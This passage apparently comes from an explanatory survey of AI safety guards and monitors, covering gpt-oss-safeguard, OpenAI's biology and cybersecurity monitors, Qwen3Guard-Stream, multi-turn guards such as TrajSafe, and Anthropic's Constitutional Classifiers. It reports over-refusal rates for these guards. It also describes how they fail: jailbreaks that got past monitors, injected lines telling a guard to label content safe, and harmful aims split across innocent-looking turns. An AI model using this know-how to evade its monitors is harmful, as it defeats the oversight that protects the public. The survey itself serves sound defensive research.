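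The clearest result is that the extra training added 11 to 14 percentage points on the test with several policies. It added only 0.025 to 0.042 to the F1 scores on the public sets, where a general model with a policy in its prompt already did fairly well. Both guards beat gpt-5-thinking on several policies, which OpenAI calls surprising for such small models, but the smaller guard led by only 0.4 points, and gpt-5-thinking beat both guards on ToxicChat. OpenAI also wrote the policies in the internal test, so the test is weak evidence of how well the guards would apply policies written by anyone else.

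### Cost, delay and other limits

OpenAI states two main limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for a complex risk that will not change soon. Second, reasoning takes time and computing power. Llama Guard needs one token to give its verdict, while gpt-oss-safeguard may write paragraphs first. In some of its 2025 launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of total compute on safety reasoning.

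To save compute, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. It sometimes also runs Safety Reasoner while the conversation continues, so users don't have to wait for the verdict but may read harmful text first.

According to the user guide, each policy added to the prompt causes a small but meaningful loss in accuracy. The guide recommends trying different combinations.

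The guard's written reasoning is useful for finding badly worded rules, but it is not a reliable record of why the guard made its decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy.

A guard of this kind may also follow instructions hidden in the content it judges. In one test, the system message told the model not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user's message tried to make it do so anyway. The larger guard resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, where it does not recommend using the guards. But the content a guard judges also arrives as a user's message, and an attacker could add a line telling the guard to label the content safe.

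### OpenAI's two-tier monitor for biology

OpenAI uses the same kind of reasoning to protect its own products. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade that checks users' messages, calls to external tools and final replies for biological threats. A fast topic classifier decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor compares the content with a written list of threats and decides whether the user may see the reply.

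The list has three main categories. Weaponisation covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. High-risk dual-use biology covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, even though vaccine researchers may need the same help. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general scientific explanations.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
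|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

The rows come from different tests. OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95, then tested it on content resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-generated labels. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases labelled by biology experts, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. The monitor's recall on everyday misuse may therefore be higher than 0.838.

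The two guards' errors also have different consequences. The worst error for safety is a miss by the topic classifier, because the reasoning monitor never examines that content. About a quarter of what the classifier does pass on is not biology, which wastes some computing power but does not affect the user. When the reasoning monitor wrongly flags a reply, the user loses that reply, and on the hard cases about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous content. For vetted researchers, it planned a separate programme that would permit dual-use answers but still block weaponisation.

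OpenAI reused the monitor for GPT-5 in August 2025. Testers on Gray Swan's public platform made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and submitted 277 high-quality reports of jailbreaks. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and judged that the other two were not real violations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with access to non-public details of the monitor, found one jailbreak that got past every layer.

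By April 2026 OpenAI had extended the design to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the cybersecurity reasoning monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error kept the institute from checking the final version.

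According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the current arrangement adds probes, and content goes to the reasoning monitor if either a text classifier or a probe flags its topic. For higher-risk uses, other probes can pause a reply midway while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures include refusals by the main model, so they do not measure the monitor's effect alone.

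### Later guards and unfamiliar policies

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced ready-made gpt-oss-safeguard policies for protecting teenagers, so developers no longer have to write their own from scratch.

Other policy-reading guards have followed, many of them much smaller. Mistral's Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents guards of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that check the behaviour of AI agents against a developer's rules. The 4-billion-parameter guard was right in 89.3% of cases on one benchmark and 71.8% on DynaBench. The older approach also continues. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a guard that has learned one policy with 14 categories and receives no policy when it runs.

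A guard may accept a new policy and still judge by what it learned in training. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by taking unsafe examples, deleting only the rules that each one violated, and counting how often a model correctly changes its verdict to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically for custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guards in a similar way, giving credit only if a guard judges the same picture correctly under two policies that require opposite verdicts.

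*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed independent test of gpt-oss-safeguard. The team, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies and asked models to list every rule the conversation violated. The easiest policies have about 16 rules that can be checked separately. The next level adds exceptions and conditions. In one privacy case, a user's urgent deadline replaces an ordinary rule with a stricter one, which requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. The hardest policies state such rules using invented concepts defined in the policy, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about harm.

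The table shows how often each model listed exactly the right rules, first with the whole policy in the prompt and then with one rule at a time.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
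| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

On this evidence, policy-reading guards do not reliably follow complicated, unfamiliar policies. Requiring an exact match is harsh when a typical conversation violates five to seven rules, but a more lenient measure gives a similar result. When the policy included exceptions and conditions, 52% of the rules marked as violated by the larger guard or the answer key were marked by only one of the two.

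Some of the difficulty comes from the test. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct labels. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed, so even a perfect guard might not score 100%. The policies were also much longer than OpenAI recommends, since the exceptions and conditions alone added about 1,200 tokens. The test also includes policies made up of invented concepts, which are rare in real use.

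Checking one rule at a time raised the larger guard's score on exceptions and conditions from 2.0% to 42.3%, which suggests that it can interpret many of the rules but cannot handle their interactions. The method takes a lot of computation, because a policy of 29 rules needs 29 runs of the guard. Someone must also work out beforehand which exceptions and conditions belong with each rule, as Zhang and colleagues did for the test. Checking rules separately helped much less with invented concepts, where the larger guard still got 92% of cases at least partly wrong.

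## Qwen3Guard-Stream: checking a reply while it is being written

Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard classify finished text, but chat services usually show a reply word by word as the main model writes it. A guard that waits for the full reply can flag harmful content only after the user has read it. The service could withhold the reply until the guard has checked it, but the user would have to wait.

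The alternative is to judge the reply while it is being written, on partial evidence. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. A guard that judges too early may stop a reply that would have stayed harmless, but if it waits for certainty, the user may already have read the dangerous part of a harmful one.

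*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two guards that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, one for each approach. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a finished prompt or reply and writes out a verdict, much as Llama Guard does. Qwen3Guard-Stream gives a verdict on every token of a reply. Both have downloadable weights and come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their harm policy has nine categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and jailbreaks, the last of which applies only to prompts.

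### Safe, controversial or unsafe

Both guards label content as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or varies between applications. Developers can treat this content as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). Mozilla.ai's software for running Qwen3Guard-Gen, documented in *qwen3 guard*, lets controversial text through only if the developer turns the strict setting off.

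The team had few examples of controversial content, so it created the label from disagreements between models. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model flagged content more readily than the other. Each pair then classified the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled a text "controversial" if the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which may not be the texts that people would argue about.

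The better setting depends on the policy the guard has to match. On prompts from Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream had an F1 of 0.857 in the strict setting and 0.755 in the loose one. On OpenAI's more permissive 2022 data, its F1 was 0.740 in the strict setting and 0.803 in the loose one.

### A verdict for every token

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 language model with added classification heads, small output layers that turn the model's internal numbers (its activations) into probabilities. One pair of heads classifies the user's message once it is complete. Another pair classifies each token of the reply, based on the user's message and the reply so far. In each pair, one head predicts which of the three severity labels applies and the other predicts the category of harm. The heads use the guard's own activations, so unlike a probe, they don't need access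 to the main model's internals.

To train the reply heads, the team needed to know where harm begins, but safety datasets usually label only whole replies. Copying the label "unsafe" onto every token would be simple, but as Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard*, it teaches the guard that harmless openings are unsafe. Zhao and colleagues located the turning point automatically:

1. They cut each unsafe or controversial reply after every token and had several language models continue each fragment.
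2. Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the completed replies. A fragment became suspect if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial, a threshold that agreed well with human labels in early tests.
3. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judged each suspect fragment as it stood, without guessing what might follow.
4. The first fragment to fail both checks marked the turning point. Its last token and all later tokens received the label of the whole reply, and the earlier tokens counted as safe.

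Language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. The third step prevents the opening itself from being labelled harmful when this happens.

Other teams have solved this problem differently. Wei and colleagues start with the copied labels, then shift them in each round of training towards the point where the guard's score rose in the previous round. Lenin and colleagues generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately for part of their training data, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began. Anthropic handles the problem in the loss function for its streaming probes.

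### Where the stop falls

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply only when it judges two tokens in a row to be unsafe or controversial, because a single mistaken verdict could otherwise cut off a good reply. Suppose a user asks how people travel by train without paying, and the main model starts writing: "Most people buy a ticket. To dodge inspectors, hide in the toilet until they pass." The table shows invented but plausible verdicts for this reply, counting each word as one token.

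| Token | Verdict | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6: Most people buy a ticket. To | safe | continue | continue |
| 7: dodge | controversial | continue | continue |
| 8: inspectors, | safe | continue | continue |
| 9: hide | controversial | continue | continue |
| 10: in | controversial | **stop** | continue |
| 11: the | unsafe | | continue |
| 12: toilet | unsafe | | **stop** |

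The word "dodge" does not stop the reply, because the guard judges the next token safe. In the strict setting, the reply stops at "in", so the user has read that people hide but not where. In the loose setting, it stops at "toilet". There, the user sees the text only up to "hide in the" if the service holds each token back until the guard has judged it, but reads the whole trick if the service shows each token immediately.

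The two-token rule also cannot catch a harmful answer that is only one token long. HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming guard from Astroware AI, covers this case by stopping when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70.

### Accuracy compared with reading the whole reply

Qwen3Guard-Stream loses a little accuracy by judging early. The table gives the average F1 scores that the Qwen team measured for replies on seven English test sets and one test in 17 languages.

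| Parameters | English, Gen | English, Stream | 17 languages, Gen | 17 languages, Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.820 | 0.792 | 0.742 | 0.706 |
| 4 billion | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.781 | 0.755 |
| 8 billion | 0.839 | 0.811 | 0.776 | 0.758 |

These averages slightly overstate both guards' performance, because the team used whichever setting, strict or loose, scored higher on each test set. A developer has to choose a setting without knowing which test set the next user's messages will resemble.

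Zhao and colleagues state that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but their tests cover only 17 languages for replies and 40 for prompts. On the 40-language test, the largest streaming guard had an average F1 of 0.827, against 0.850 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. The gap was much wider for the smallest streaming guard, which scored 0.644 against 0.748. The team warns that the streaming guard may make more errors in languages with little training data.

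*PGuard* (2026), from another team at Alibaba, measured false alarms on ordinary traffic. In the strict setting, the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.12% of replies to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. In WildChat, it flagged 1.94% of replies and 9.95% of prompts. A service that blocked only flagged replies would therefore interrupt far fewer of these users than one that also blocked flagged prompts. Some of the flags may be correct, since the test treats all this traffic as harmless and Qwen's policy is broad.

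Two guards from 2026 perform nearly as well as Qwen3Guard-Gen while still judging token by token. HaloGuard 2.0 has only 0.8 billion parameters, and PGuard is a probe. Each team compared its guard with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen guards on a different collection of test sets, so the columns below can't be compared with each other.

| Guard | F1 on replies, HaloGuard comparison | F1 on replies, PGuard comparison |
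|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.836 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.804 | 0.830 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.836 | – |
| PGuard, best version | – | 0.860 |

HaloGuard's result should be discounted somewhat because Lenin and colleagues studied the guard's mistakes on these same test sets and generated training data to correct them, although they kept the test items out of training. The guard still missed 30% of the harmful replies in WildGuard's test set. PGuard's best version carries a memory from one token to the next. A version without that memory, reading the same main model, scored only 0.795, which suggests that harm is easier to recognise as it builds up over several tokens than from any single token's activations.

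### How soon the guard detects harm

To test the timing, Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first harmful sentence in each of 813 replies, excluding replies on which the annotators disagreed. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell within that sentence in 86.0% of cases. This is a good result, but a flag at the end of the sentence may come after the crucial detail. The guard did worse on 569 replies that included a reasoning model's "thinking" text, which is long and loosely organised, detecting harm within the first 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time.

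The guard may also stop a reply too soon. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the harmful tokens in 300 replies and found that the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model tended to stop before the first of them. They suspect that it reacts to isolated keywords. Stopping early does little damage when the reply is about to become harmful, but a guard that reacts to keywords would also interrupt harmless replies that contain them.

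Lenin and colleagues found another cause of early stops while building HaloGuard. In their first set of training data, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the very first token. A guard can score well on such data by judging the user's prompt and ignoring the reply. To check for this, they made 332 pairs of replies to the same prompt, one harmless and one that turned harmful partway through. Their first guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful reply, it typically first did so 40 tokens before the harm.

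They then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new replies, about half of them harmless, and averaged its weights with those of the original. The averaged model produced 38% fewer false positives on the public test sets but did not fully solve the timing problem. In an earlier round, the retrained copy alone caught 72.6% of harm that began mid-reply, while the averaged model caught 47.6%. However, the retrained copy had a lower overall F1, at 0.763 against 0.810.

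Measuring how far into a reply a guard flags it doesn't show whether the reply had become harmful by then, because the guard can react to the prompt. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful replies its guard detected were flagged within the first 10% of their tokens. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its guard, which checks a reply sentence by sentence, caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences. The corresponding average for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream was about 70%. SentGuard also flagged fewer harmless replies, 7.4% against 9.3%, so its lead is not simply the result of flagging more. But its largest lead was on a test set that its developers built.

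### Running cost

Qwen3Guard-Gen could also monitor a growing reply, but it would have to reprocess the text at every check. For a 320-token reply checked every 32 tokens, it would process 1,760 tokens of reply text. Qwen3Guard-Stream keeps its earlier computations and processes each of the 320 tokens once. In the Qwen team's timing test, Qwen3Guard-Stream's running time grew almost in proportion to the reply's length.

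Qwen3Guard-Stream is still a second language model, with its own memory and processing. *PGuard* reports that serving a main model with a large separate guard costs up to 2.7 times as much as serving the main model alone. Because PGuard is a probe, it reduced the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by only 0.8% to 2.3%.

HaloGuard needs less computation because it is small. Running on one high-end graphics processor, it can check 64 replies at once, processing one token of each every 23.7 milliseconds. At that load, it can keep up with a main model that writes about 42 tokens per second for each user, but a faster model would have to wait for it.

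### What happens after a stop

Once the guard flags a reply, the developer's software can stop the reply, replace the rest with a safe ending, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. The software can also delete the text already on screen, but the user may have read or copied it by then, and deletion also removes the harmless part of the reply.

A short buffer avoids much of this problem. Yu and colleagues hold back each sentence until their guard has approved it, while the main model writes the next one. In simulations with replies of average length, this added 36 milliseconds in total at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, compared with 576 milliseconds if the main model paused for every check. The user still has to wait for the first sentence, and harm that becomes apparent only over several sentences can still get through.

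With a buffer, the software can also discard the flagged text and have the main model try again. Zhao and colleagues tested this with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens. After a flag, CARE rolls the reply back and prompts the main model to reflect on the problem before continuing, with up to five retries. They used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream to protect the small model Qwen3-4B against jailbreak prompts. With Qwen3-4B's thinking mode off, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judge model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to WildGuard. A judge model's rating of the replies' quality also rose, from 50.0 to 66.4.

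The retries made users wait for 70 extra tokens on average, or 101 with thinking mode on. At 50 tokens per second, that is a delay of one and a half to two seconds. About one reply in seven was still unsafe by the stricter judge's count.

Regeneration also makes false alarms less disruptive, because when the guard flags a harmless reply, the user may still get a useful answer after a short delay. If the software ends the reply instead, a cascade can reduce false stops. On Alpaca, PGuard flagged 0.215% of replies, and a second guard that reasoned about each flagged reply cut the share blocked to 0.056%.

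## An experiment on harm that builds up over a conversation

A streaming guard monitors one reply token by token, but harm can also build up over several exchanges, or turns. A user can split a harmful aim into questions that each look harmless. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) give the example of a user who asks for one innocuous fact after another about a person, until the answers together identify that person. They define this failure by three conditions: the conversation as a whole violates the harm policy, every turn scores below the guard's threshold, and a guard that took earlier turns into account could have detected the violation.

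### Triggers that add up over several turns

One solution is to score each turn separately and combine the scores. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that averaging them does not work. If every message scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the average stays at 0.5 however long the user persists. Corll's formula takes the highest score and adds as much as 0.45, in proportion to the share of turns that look suspicious. Four turns at 0.5 give 0.95, which triggers the guard, while one such turn among four gives only 0.61.

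This trigger caught 90.8% of attacks assembled from known jailbreak phrases and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. But the underlying scores come from a search for suspicious phrases, and the trigger caught none of the attacks that escalated gradually in innocent language.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a running total instead:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ)

Λ(t) is the risk score of the current turn on a log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of harm. κ is the average score in harmless conversations, so a turn adds to the total only when its score is above that average. If κ is −3 and three turns score −2, −1 and 0, the total rises to 1, then 3, then 6. A guard with its trigger at 5 would intervene on the third turn, although no single turn had more than a 50% chance of being harmful.

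### Giving the guard the whole history

The other solution is for the guard to reread the whole conversation at every turn, which takes more compute. In a conversation of ten turns with 300 tokens each, this means processing 16,500 tokens, compared with 3,000 if the guard reads each turn once. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) cut the history from about 3,200 tokens to 173 by keeping only the user's messages, arranged as a list. After training on these lists, Qwen3Guard-Gen caught 93.8% of attacks, up from 54.9% with full conversations, but Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 75.1% to 24.1%.

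Including the conversation's history can also make a detector miss more harm at the same rate of false alarms. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the WildChat conversations, the detector caught 50.8% of the attacks when it scored each user message separately, but only 32.0% when it scored all of them together. On a second main model, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector was barely better than chance either way.

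Harmless text seems to dilute the evidence of harm. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short test texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and ran 15 guard configurations on them. As the total length grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, average recall fell by 50 percentage points. The share of safe texts that the guards recognised as safe fell by only 1.3 points, so the extra length mostly made the guards miss harmful texts.

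Relevant history can instead make a guard more accurate. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a small guard, reports false alarms on remarks such as "Like a gun?", which mean little without the question before them. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), giving a detector the user's earlier messages reduced its false positive rate from 51% to 22% and slightly reduced the number of attacks it missed.

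A guard can also store a few facts instead of the full text. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that records, for example, which permissions the agent has accumulated and how often it has attempted something unsafe. The guard caught all 95 harmful steps with this record and none without it. It raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions, but that sample is so small that a guard with a 5% false positive rate would also raise none more than a quarter of the time.

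### The harm amplification study

In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (June 2026) compared several guards on conversations in which harm builds up. They define harm amplification as a main model enabling a malicious user, over an extended interaction, to do harm beyond the user's own abilities. The model may supply expertise, for example by helping a novice debug ransomware, or volume, for example by writing hundreds of targeted phishing emails.

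The team started from harmful requests in two public test sets and kept those that met three criteria:

- The user needs substantial help from the model, beyond what a web search would provide.
- The result is something usable, such as working code or a plan for a specific target, and not general information.
- The task divides naturally into at least three stages.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the requests, rewrote many that failed the check, and turned each one into a plan of about four steps. The researchers verified the results. They prepared harmless plans in the same way from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look risky. The final test used 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios.

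Another language model, Qwen3-14B, played the user. It followed the plan but worded each message in response to the main model's last reply. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini.

The harm score is the share of malicious conversations in which the main model produces harmful content, as judged by WildGuard. Llama-3.1-8B's harm score was 9.85% when the simulated user asked for everything in one message and 86.36% when the user followed the plan. Having more chances to fail would explain only part of this increase, because four independent chances at 9.85% would produce a score of about 34%. The score also rose from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B and from zero to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini.

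### TrajSafe, the authors' own monitor

TrajSafe is a guard built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Before each reply, it reads the conversation so far and chooses one of twelve actions. The default, "pass", lets the main model answer normally. The others include adding a caveat, asking about the user's purpose, removing operational details, suggesting a safer goal and refusing outright. TrajSafe has no score threshold and intervenes whenever it chooses an action other than "pass". It intervenes by writing an instruction for the main model, which still writes the reply.

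In one example, a parent alternated between asking how to secretly monitor a teenager's phone and asking about open parental controls. TrajSafe intervened in the two turns about secret monitoring and passed the other three.

Guo and colleagues first trained TrajSafe on examples of the actions, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. The reward was

R = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s

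where h is the harmfulness of the conversation according to an automatic classifier, and s measures whether TrajSafe intervened sparingly. In a harmless conversation, s is 1 if TrajSafe never intervenes. A single intervention in five turns reduces it to 0.24. In a malicious conversation, s is 0 for no intervention and 1 for one or two, and each further intervention costs 0.3.

During this training, TrajSafe tried two different responses at each turn and continued the conversation from both. With Llama-3.1-8B as the main model, the harm score was 40.91% after the first stage of training, 20.45% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 9.85% with this branching method.

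### Results

All the guards received the full conversation history. When Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard flagged something, the software inserted a standard warning for the main model instead of blocking the conversation. The prompted monitor in the table is a language model that was instructed to do TrajSafe's job but not trained for it. Over-refusal is the share of harmless conversations in which the main model refused a request unnecessarily.

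| Guard | Harm score, Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless turns with an intervention, Llama-3.1-8B | Harm score, GPT-5-mini | Over-refusal, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.36% | 8.90% | – | 14.39% | 12.33% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompt and reply | 53.03% | 23.29% | 9.23% | 12.12% | 18.49% |
| Llama Guard 4, prompt and reply | 51.52% | 31.51% | 11.59% | 12.12% | 17.81% |
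| gpt-oss-safeguard, prompt and reply | 37.12% | 32.19% | 13.00% | 11.36% | 17.12% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, prompt only | 29.55% | 55.48% | 23.24% | 6.06% | 53.42% |
| Prompted monitor | 54.55% | 34.25% | 94.25% | 9.85% | 26.71% |
| TrajSafe | 9.85% | 11.64% | 5.41% | 0.76% | 15.07% |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the existing guards prevented a good deal of harm but also caused many refusals in harmless conversations. The most effective of them, gpt-oss-safeguard reading only prompts, led the main model to refuse something in more than half of those conversations. TrajSafe lowered the harm score to the level for a user who asks for everything at once, and raised over-refusal by less than three points. It took 12.9 seconds per turn, compared with 18.3 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 9.6 with no guard.

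The guards that read prompts and replies added little to GPT-5-mini. Its unguarded score of 14.39% was 19 conversations, which these guards reduced to 15 or 16. One likely reason is that guards and main models tend to miss the same requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent indirectly worded harmful requests to a main model, Google's Gemma-4-31B. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests that Gemma refused, but only 4% of those it answered. Karne tested single messages, so the result may not hold for whole conversations.

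### How much the comparison proves

The comparison favours TrajSafe in several ways. For example, Guo and colleagues trained it on 600 scenarios from the same collection as the test scenarios, while the other guards had no such training. But they also ran a test based on AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks for AI agents, and had a different language model write the plans. With Llama-3.1-8B, TrajSafe's harm score in this test was 15.38%, compared with 32.69% for gpt-oss-safeguard reading prompts, so its advantage does not depend entirely on familiar scenarios.

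The interventions also differed, since TrajSafe wrote specific instructions while the other guards could only trigger a standard warning. In malicious conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-safeguard intervened in 76% of turns when reading prompts and TrajSafe in 40%, yet TrajSafe prevented far more harm. Llama-3.1-8B may have ignored many of the warnings. The harm scores therefore don't measure how often the guards missed harmful content, and a service that blocked every flagged message would get different results.

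The users were simulated, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that language models cannot reproduce the variety of real adversaries. The simulated users also did not try to learn how TrajSafe behaves and get around it. Synthetic conversations can make a guard look much better than it is. Mishra and colleagues found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 separated harmful from harmless synthetic conversations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. It scored only 0.695 on attacks written by people, while a small Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on them.

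The conversations were also short. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed simulated conversations to a depth of 101 and found that the share of safe replies had already fallen from nearly 100% to about 45% by depth 11.

The harmless scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the over-refusal rates do not predict how often ordinary users would be refused. But TrajSafe may intervene more often on unfamiliar material. It intervened on 12.9% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam, sometimes mistaking a medical exam question for a real patient asking for advice. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the exam fell by only 0.4 points.

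WildGuard, the judge in the study, can miss harm in long texts. When Chen and colleagues tested it, its recall fell from 86% on texts of 256 words to 14% at about 4,000 words. Their texts were mostly irrelevant padding, so a conversation about one harmful project should be easier to judge. Judging each reply separately would avoid the length problem but could miss harm that appears only when several replies are combined. Since WildGuard judged every system, its errors probably affect the absolute scores more than the systems' ranking.

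### What the intervention turn rate leaves out

Guo and colleagues measure efficiency by the intervention turn rate, the share of turns in which a guard does anything other than pass. This counts a brief caveat the same as a refusal. With Llama-3.1-8B, the prompted monitor intervened in 94.25% of harmless turns, but the main model refused something in only 34.25% of those conversations. The prompt-only gpt-oss-safeguard intervened in 23.24% of harmless turns, but the main model refused something in 55.48% of conversations. The rate also makes for an uneven comparison because TrajSafe's training directly rewarded it for intervening rarely.

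The rate also doesn't show whether an intervention came in time. Yan and colleagues measure this by detection lead, the number of turns by which a guard's first flag precedes the main model's first harmful reply. Five guards that judged each turn separately had negative average leads on all three test sets, from −0.07 to −0.89 turns, so on average they flagged the attack too late. SafeDream, which uses the running total and also predicts how the conversation might continue, flagged attacks 1.06 to 1.20 turns ahead. It wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations, which would still be far too many for most public services.

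A flag can also come too early, before there is any reason to interrupt. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, count a first flag as well timed only if it falls between an AI agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's goal. In one example, this window runs from message 25 to message 68. They tested 17 monitor configurations on tasks that users had split into innocent-looking parts. Their own monitors, which judge the agent's actions, separated harmful from harmless transcripts well (AUROC 0.95), but every configuration was poor at placing its first flag inside the window.

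## Constitutional Classifiers: guarding against weapons-related requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard only against help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whereas most of the guards described so far cover many kinds of harm. Anthropic designed them to withstand attackers who keep trying for weeks. The first generation dates from January 2025 and the second from January 2026. Such classifiers also determine which requests Claude Fable 5 passes to a less capable model.

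*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question and so turn a guarded model into an unguarded one. Someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that works on only one question is therefore of little use to them.

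### The constitution

The harm policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, lists forbidden and allowed content in ordinary language. The published example covers only chemical weapons. Its forbidden list includes acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading export controls.

The allowed list is far longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as common medicines and school laboratory work, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry. It also includes harmful requests from other fields, such as writing ransomware or counterfeiting money, because the guard is only supposed to catch requests about chemical weapons.

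Adding training examples from the allowed list made the classifiers more than 40% more robust to attack. These harmless examples helped because the team fixed the share of harmless requests that the classifiers could flag. A classifier that mistakes chemistry homework for weapons work needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

### Training data from the constitution

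Language models wrote most of the training examples:

1. A model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests for every category in the constitution.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless replies to those requests.
3. Another model removed replies that were refusals after all.
4. Software then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

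The team added harmless requests and replies collected by contractors to keep false positives down. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a category to the constitution and generate examples instead of collecting them. It still has to retrain the classifiers because, unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, they do not receive their rules as input when they run.

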